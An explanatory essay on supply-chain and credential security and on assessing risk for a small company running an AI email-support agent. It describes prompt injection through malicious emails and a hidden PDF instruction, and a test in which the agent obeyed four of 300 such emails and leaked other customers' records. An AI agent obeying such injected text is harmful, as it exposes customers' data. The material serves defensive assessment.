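The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive late. In a discussion below Brockmeier's (2026) *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, one reader pointed out that attackers can now use language models to study a fix and quickly work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Tools therefore exempt security fixes from the delay. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day delay the default in Dependabot, its service for proposing dependency updates, but GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says security updates still go out immediately. The exemption works only if someone has identified the update as a security fix. It also gives attackers a reason to present a malicious release as a security fix, although a false security warning would attract attention.

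Waiting periods also delay ordinary updates. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that his company's rule against installing releases less than seven days old blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and that those he checked were all normal releases. This is a modest inconvenience, but twelve days at one company is too short a trial to show a benefit.

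Cal Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new releases depend on others to install them first and get hacked. Woodruff replies that they mostly depend on security companies, which scan new releases because finding malware makes them money. Recent cases support both views. Security companies spotted the malicious Tensorlake kit and the October version of LiteLLM within minutes. But in March a developer investigated LiteLLM because his machine had frozen, and PyPI received 13 reports from worried users. If everybody waited, scanners would still find some malicious releases, but users could not discover the ones scanners missed until the delay ended.

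Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. During that time, the registry could scan the release and notify the maintainers, who would recognise one they hadn't made. Everyone would get the protection without configuring anything. Woodruff agrees that this would be better but thinks instant publication is now hard to take away. Urgent fixes would also need a way around the queue, as they do when users set their own delay.

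People can make mistakes when setting up the delay itself. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. By April 2026 only 135 had adopted a delay, and one other project had typed "default" instead of "default-days", so its four-day delay had no effect. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, mentions a compromise in which an old version of pnpm ignored the delay setting. npm and pnpm now stop with an error when they don't recognise a setting, so a developer will notice the problem. Dependabot's new default protects projects whose maintainers never think about delays.

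### Blocking leaks and revoking keys

A scanner can block a commit that contains a string in a known key format. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect but fairly persuasive. Strangers tried the planted keys within minutes, hours before AWS restricted the Codatus keys, so a response after publication is likely to come too late to prevent the first use. Blocking the commit prevents the exposure, provided that the scanner recognises the key and the developer doesn't override it.

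Automatic revocation is still worthwhile because many owners leave leaked keys working for years. GitHub runs a service that revokes leaked GitHub tokens when people report them, wherever they were found, and in March 2026 it extended the service to more types of token. But a provider can revoke only the keys it issued. The key that LiteLLM leaked in May gave access to the company's own experimental platform, so GitHub's service would probably not have helped.

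In June GitHub also gave large customers a way to revoke all of one user's credentials at once. After the first attack on Trivy, the team replaced the credentials it knew about but missed some. Revoking them all at once doesn't require anyone to remember each credential, although it covers only GitHub credentials and may interrupt legitimate work.

Some of GitHub's other changes prevent errors by making the safer behavior the default. By default, the standard add-on for fetching code no longer fetches a stranger's code in the kind of workflow that let attackers into Trivy and TanStack. Version 12 of npm runs installation scripts only if the developer approves them. On machines with that version, this would have stopped the installation hook in the malicious Tensorlake kit, but not malicious code that runs when a program loads the package. GitHub has not reported how many attacks these changes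 have prevented.

### A vault that the agent cannot read

A credential vault keeps keys out of an AI agent's reach, much as Cloudflare's sandboxes do. The agent requests a connection by name, such as "GitHub", and the vault adds the key outside the agent's environment, so a malicious email can't make the agent reveal it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a test that Corvic AI staff ran on the company's own vault in September 2026. They ran code in the agent's sandbox to try to find or misuse the keys for two connections. The code searched the sandbox's settings and twelve places where programs often store credentials. It also sent requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive, which would have revealed a key attached to the wrong request. A request to GitHub had to succeed, because a sandbox with no working connections would have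 passed every other test.

All 16 security checks passed, but one connection failed because the vault put the key for an economic data service in the wrong part of the request. The service rejected the request, and no key leaked. Someone's configuration error can therefore make a key unusable even while the vault protects it.

The tests covered much less than the full threat. The team didn't test redirects, in which a website forwards a request to another address, or trusted services that an attacker has taken over. It also didn't verify the vault's encryption, its audit logs or the separation between customers. Nor did it run a standard set of prompt-injection attacks against an agent that uses the vault, a test the team calls the most valuable next step.

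Even a perfect vault doesn't limit what an agent may do with a connection. A hidden instruction in a PDF could still make the email agent forward another customer's records without the attacker needing the database password. The paper's own risk scores, which are expert judgements, fall from 20 to 4 for a key that an intruder finds in the sandbox, but only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions.

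### Reviews of controls and the problem of selection

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that had measured how well many different security controls work. Attack surface management, which means finding and closing systems that outsiders can reach unnecessarily, was consistently the most effective. The speed of installing patches came second. Woods and Seymour both disclose ties to Coalition, which sells cyber insurance. An insurer has a financial reason to learn which controls reduce losses, though its customers may not be typical.

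Fast patching ranks high, and a company can combine it with waiting before installing if it delays routine updates and installs security fixes immediately. A company that delayed every update by a week to avoid poisoned packages could easily end up less safe.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly judged in November 2026 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, CyberScoop reported. This is expert opinion about the attacks the agency knew about, so it may not hold for the most skilful ones, which are the hardest to detect. It also leaves open how to get organisations to follow good practice consistently.

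Most evidence on safeguards comes from organisations that chose their own, which can distort the results in either direction. Careful organisations that adopt a safeguard may also do many other things well, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. Organisations that expect attacks may adopt it first, which makes it look less effective. *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk by Woods and Böhme, shows that simple statistical comparisons can produce spurious results.

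In an invented example, 100 banks all use a control that halves their risk, so attackers break into ten of them instead of 20. None of 100 bakeries use the control, and attackers break into two of them because few attackers target bakeries. The break-in rate is 10% with the control and 2% without it, so a naive comparison would suggest that the control causes break-ins. A fair comparison would compare banks that use the control with banks that don't.

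Differences between organisations matter less when the effect is large. In Microsoft's data, accounts without multi-factor login were about 127 times as likely to be compromised as accounts with it. Such differences could change that number considerably, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. They could easily hide or produce an effect as small as the 1.7 points from phishing training, so measuring that effect required a randomised trial.

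## Assessing the security of a whole system

Trials and field data show how well a safeguard works across many organisations, but a company also has to find the weak points in its own system. Suppose the email-agent company has 40 employees and uses its agent for customer support. The agent runs in a sandbox, which an outside firm tested last month without finding a way out. The managing director wants to know whether customers' data is safe.

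The sandbox test covers only one way of reaching the data. To assess the whole system, the company's security lead can name the asset and the attacker, then map every route from the attacker to the asset. For each route, she can list the safeguards and record the age and source of the evidence for each one. She can then look for any single credential or person that could defeat several safeguards, run tests, and help the director decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. All the figures for this company are invented.

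### The asset and the attacker

"Safe" is too vague to estimate, so she estimates the chance that an outsider obtains the records of more than 1,000 customers within the next year, a loss people would recognise if it happened. Sending one customer's record to a stranger would also be harmful, but it needs a separate assessment because it would happen by different routes.

An assessor can classify attackers with a scale from the research organisation RAND (2024), which defined five security levels for protecting the weights of advanced AI models. Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

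| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or take whatever target they find |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their routine operations |
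| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, a level it considered unattainable in 2024. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

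RAND's June 2024 revision made only minor changes, but other work has since extended the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to protect research know-how, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for the top level. Attackers may also be getting stronger. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to give more and more help to attackers with few resources, so a defence that stopped SL2-class attackers in 2024 may not stop them now.

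The email-agent company rents its model and has no weights to protect, so it can use RAND's scale of attackers but not RAND's list of 38 attack routes. The list includes prompt injection only when it makes the system run code, but a support agent could disclose customer records without running any code.

She chooses SL2. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who collect AI access tokens and use AI-assisted tools to work faster, and a small company could easily be among their targets. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at this level, so she also notes that she has left them out.

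### Drawing the routes

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explains how to calculate the cost of an attack from an attack tree like the one Ladisa and colleagues drew for open-source software. The branches below a goal are either alternatives (an OR node) or steps that the attacker must all complete (an AND node). If each branch has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

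In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person a better salary might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then be to threaten them, which would cost $60,000. Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. It included attacks, such as recording what the user types, that were much easier than breaking the encryption, although people worried about the length of the keys.

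The security lead uses probabilities instead of costs. At an AND node, she multiplies together the probability that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. At an OR node, she uses the formula for combining routes.

One branch concerns the vendor of the company's support platform, which holds a token for the customer database. Thieves would have to break into the vendor and then find that the token lets them export everything. She puts the first step at 5% to 8% a year. She puts the second at 10% to 20%, because the company asked for a token restricted to open support tickets. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5% to 1.6% chance of theft by this route each year.

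The branch has a close precedent in an attack from August 2025. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records, and used them to export large amounts of data from those companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

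An attack on the cloud platform Vercel in April 2026 shows why the tree should also include tools that employees choose for themselves. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) describes how attackers compromised Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee was using. Through the tool they took over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there they read some customers' credentials. Context.ai said Vercel wasn't its customer, so a tree drawn from Vercel's list of suppliers would probably have left out this route.

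Schneier recommends giving the tree to somebody else, who may think of more attacks, and repeating this over several months if necessary. At the email-agent company, a support worker would be a good choice, because she knows which tools her colleagues have connected to their accounts.

### Safeguards and the age of the evidence

The finished tree has six main routes. For each one, the security lead estimates the chance that it leads to the loss within a year, assuming the safeguards work as the company's records describe. She then checks when anyone last tested those safeguards.

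She leaves an estimate unchanged if somebody tested the safeguard within the past six months and nothing relevant has changed since. Otherwise she keeps the lower limit, since the safeguard may be working perfectly well, but raises the upper limit to her estimate for a system without it. For the vendor's token, the upper limit becomes 8%, which assumes that thieves who break into the vendor can export everything.

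| Route | Main safeguard | Latest evidence | As recorded | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff account | Multi-factor login | Login test, last week | 1–4% | 1–4% |
| Poisoned package | Three-day wait before installing | Trial installation, 2 months ago | 1–3% | 1–3% |
| Agent obeys a malicious email | Filter and instructions | 300 test emails, 9 months ago, on an older model | 0.5–2% | 0.5–20% |
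| Breach at the vendor | Restricted token | Vendor's audit report, 16 months old | 0.5–1.6% | 0.5–8% |
| Forgotten database key | Rotation every 90 days | Written policy, never checked | 0.2–1% | 0.2–12% |
| Escape from the sandbox | Isolation | Outside penetration test, last month | 0.1–0.5% | 0.1–0.5% |

On the recorded figures, stolen staff accounts have the highest upper limit and forgotten keys the fifth highest. After discounting, the agent ranks first, forgotten keys second, the vendor third and staff accounts fourth. Staff accounts drop only because the company has less reason to trust the safeguards on the other three routes.

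If the routes are independent, the total risk is between 3.3% and 11.5% using the recorded figures, and between 3.3% and 40% after discounting. It would reach 40% only if every route were as bad as she fears, which is unlikely. A perfect sandbox would lower the 40% to 39.7%.

The discounted ranking is better for deciding what to test than what to rebuild. A wide range means the company doesn't know whether a safeguard works, and finding out may take only an hour. The six-month limit is arbitrary, and a change to the system can make evidence useless much sooner.

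### One account behind several safeguards

The table treats the routes as separate, so the security lead also lists the accounts that can switch off or bypass each safeguard. The founder's cloud account appears on almost every line. It can read the database, change the sandbox's network rules, edit the build pipeline and reset colleagues' second login step. The founder also approves unusual data exports.

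The same account can appear under several branches of an attack tree, so stealing it may give an attacker all of those routes at once. The simplest remedy is to split its permissions between accounts. The founder can use an ordinary account for daily work, a second person can approve exports, and the account that controls everything can be locked away except in emergencies.

In June 2026, attackers used one such credential against Klue, which sells software for tracking business competitors. *Cybersecurity Alert*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, reports that a single service-account credential gave them access to Klue's internal systems. There they took the tokens that connected Klue to customers' accounts on Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026)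 adds that it was an old testing credential that Klue no longer used but had never disabled. A list of safeguards based on current systems would easily miss such a credential.

### Testing the doubtful safeguards

The security lead tests the agent first, sending the current version 300 malicious emails. In four cases it looks up other customers' records and includes them in its reply. An engineer changes the database connection, rather than the agent's instructions, so that the agent can open only the record of the customer it is answering. When the security lead repeats the test, the agent still sometimes obeys a malicious email, but the database blocks the request. She lowers the range to 0.2–2%. An attacker who forges a customer's address could still obtain that customer's record, but that risk belongs in the separate assessment of small leaks.

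She then lists every key that the database accepts and tries each one. A contractor's key from a pilot project 18 months ago still works, so the written policy was wrong. She revokes the key and puts this route at 0.5–3%. She raises the lower limit because she now knows that the company forgets to revoke old keys.

The vendor's token turns out to be unrestricted. Somebody asked for a restriction, but the vendor never set it up. The range becomes 5–8%, which is narrower than before but much worse at the lower end. Together the tests narrow the total from 3.3–40% to 7.6–19%.

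#### A drill with a planted key

Dealing with a leak on a Friday afternoon is harder than finding an old key in a planned check. To practise, the security lead creates a cloud key that opens only an empty account, and sets up three test services that use the key, so that revoking it carelessly will break something. She then commits the key to a public GitHub repository without telling the engineers on duty.

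| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:50 | The key becomes public |
| 16:52 | A warning email arrives |
| 17:40 | An engineer reads it |
| 18:25 | She has found all three services that use the key |
| 19:30 | All three work with a new key |
| 19:35 | She revokes the old key and confirms that it no longer works |

Revocation took 165 minutes. Within minutes, strangers had tried the planted keys on GitHub, and Codatus saw most first visits about eight minutes after a repository became public. Attackers can also exploit a working key quickly. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes attackers who found keys in a public storage folder and gained full control of the account in under ten minutes. If the key had been real and had wide permissions, an attacker could therefore have taken over the company's cloud account before the engineer opened the email.

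The same 165 minutes would probably be fast enough for keys posted elsewhere. Help Net Security reported that in Clutch Security's test, attackers took several hours to use keys posted on the text-sharing site Pastebin and one to five days for keys on GitLab, Reddit or Stack Overflow. A post on longform.social describes much faster attempts to use decoy keys on servers set up to look like AI applications. Attackers tested these keys 30 to 105 seconds after copying them and were still trying them 17 hours after the servers had gone. These times come from only six cases, so they are a rough guide at best.

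An automatic response can be much faster than an engineer. In ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, a researcher published a key on GitLab with automatic detection switched on, and AWS restricted it 22 seconds later. On GitHub, the restrictions on Codatus' keys took hours. But GitLab offered automatic detection only on its most expensive plan, and the feature did nothing by default.

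During the drill, the email went unread for 48 minutes, and the engineer needed another 45 to find out which services used the key. The company could send such warnings to a phone and keep a list of the services that depend on each key. If that cuts the next drill to 15 minutes, revocation will still come too late to prevent the first use on GitHub, but an intruder would have 15 minutes instead of nearly three hours. The written procedure also needs an exception for keys stolen from an infected machine, because malware like that in the Tensorlake kit may delete files when the owner cancels a token.

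### The remaining risk as an argument

The vendor is now the largest known risk. The director could accept it, change vendors, buy insurance or send the vendor less data. She decides to send only open support tickets, about 300 at a time, and to delete the full copy. Thieves would then have to stay in the vendor's systems for a long time to collect 1,000 records, so the security lead estimates the chance of a theft by this route at 0.1–1%. The estimated total risk falls to between 3% and 13%.

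That is close to the range based on the company's original records, but the company has now tested the safeguards that the range relies on. The director accepts the remaining risk for six months and names someone to review it. The review happens sooner if the company changes the model, gives the agent a new tool or loses an administrator.

An assurance case can record why an assessor found a system's security acceptable. It divides a claim into sub-claims, each supported by evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the other parts: arguments that connect the evidence to the claims, side claims that state further assumptions, and defeaters, which are doubts about any of these. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposed this version of the method, says that people writing a case should search systematically for defeaters and record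 how they answered each one.

In the company's case, the main claim is that an SL2 attacker is unlikely to obtain more than 1,000 records this year. One sub-claim is that no forgotten key opens the database, and the evidence is the security lead's list of keys. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the sub-claim is false, such as the discovery that a former contractor can still log in. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence without showing that the sub-claim is false. For example, the list may come from the cloud provider and leave out passwords that somebody created inside the database.

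*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. Evidence that the monitoring can detect such attacks would not show that it does so in time. The developer can address this kind of objection, called a defeater, by providing better evidence, changing the system, or recording it as a residual doubt. The method doesn't determine how much doubt is acceptable, because that depends on what could go wrong.

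A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

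OpenAI has since started to adopt the idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it listed safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. OpenAI's cases deal largely with what its own models might do, but its decision not to rely on sandboxing alone, made after a July incident involving Hugging Face, also applies to the email-agent company.

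### Guesses, missing routes and gaming

Critics can fairly object that the numbers are guesses, but RAND's are largely guesses too. Its experts rated each attack's feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Many gave only comments or ranges, so RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions.

Guesses are still useful for decisions that don't depend on the exact figures. For example, more work on the sandbox can lower the company's risk by at most half a percentage point anywhere within the final ranges. But the ranges overlap too much to show whether a stolen staff account (1–4%) or a forgotten key (0.5–3%) is the greater danger, and single figures of 2.5% and 1.75% would hide that uncertainty. The limits of the ranges are guesses too, and the security lead should widen them if drills and tests keep surprising her.

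Missing routes are a more serious problem. The company's argument depends on its six routes being the only important ones, and testing those six cannot show that. RAND assumes that some routes are unknown even to experts. The security lead could add a seventh line for unknown routes, with a range of perhaps 1–5%, but this would show the problem without solving it.

Safeguards that work regardless of how an intruder got in are a better answer. An alarm on bulk exports can work whether the thief came through a vendor, a laptop or an unknown vulnerability, and so can decoy keys. Atlassian published a tool called SPACECRAB that creates decoy keys, records where each one is and who owns it, and raises an alert when someone uses one. If a company stores a decoy only on a vendor's platform and someone tries it, the vendor has probably had a breach. Decoys have to look real, and *PHANTOM* (2026)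 treats believability as a matter of both the key's format and how well it fits its surroundings. Decoys can't prevent the first theft, though, and a careful intruder may never touch them.

A score also gives people a reason to improve the score instead of the system. Under the six-month rule, a team could narrow its range just before a review by repeating 300 emails that it knows the agent resists. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that authors can create an illusion of rigour by manipulating measures of confidence or including superficial defeaters. It recommends recording the reasons for every defeater, especially when somebody dismisses it, so that a reviewer can check them.

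The company can also have someone outside the agent's team choose the test emails and avoid tying anyone's bonus to the total. If a manager wants a single number, the security lead could instead show the three weakest safeguards and when each was last tested. These steps won't stop someone determined to cheat, but they make cheating harder than doing the test properly.

### What a small company can afford

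Most of this work takes more time than money. Two or three people can probably draw a useful tree in an afternoon, and listing every key that opens the database may take another. A drill needs one harmless key and someone to time it. The most valuable changes at the email-agent company also took more time than money: restricting the agent's access, revoking an old key, deleting a vendor's copy of the data and splitting up the founder's account.

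RAND's SL1 measures are a sensible minimum. They include multi-factor login, limiting each account to the access it needs, regular updates and checking the reputation of new software. RAND advises organisations at this stage to use established security products rather than build their own, because home-built products are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones.

SL2 is harder for a firm of 40 people, because it requires outside reviews and qualified security staff who are always available. The firm may have to pay a service to watch for alerts at night, or accept that a leak on a Friday evening will take longer to fix. RAND introduces decoys only at SL3, but a few decoy keys are cheap enough to use earlier. A full assurance case for every system would be excessive. For the customer database, it is probably enough to write one page with the main claim, the evidence, the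 unanswered doubts and the next review date.
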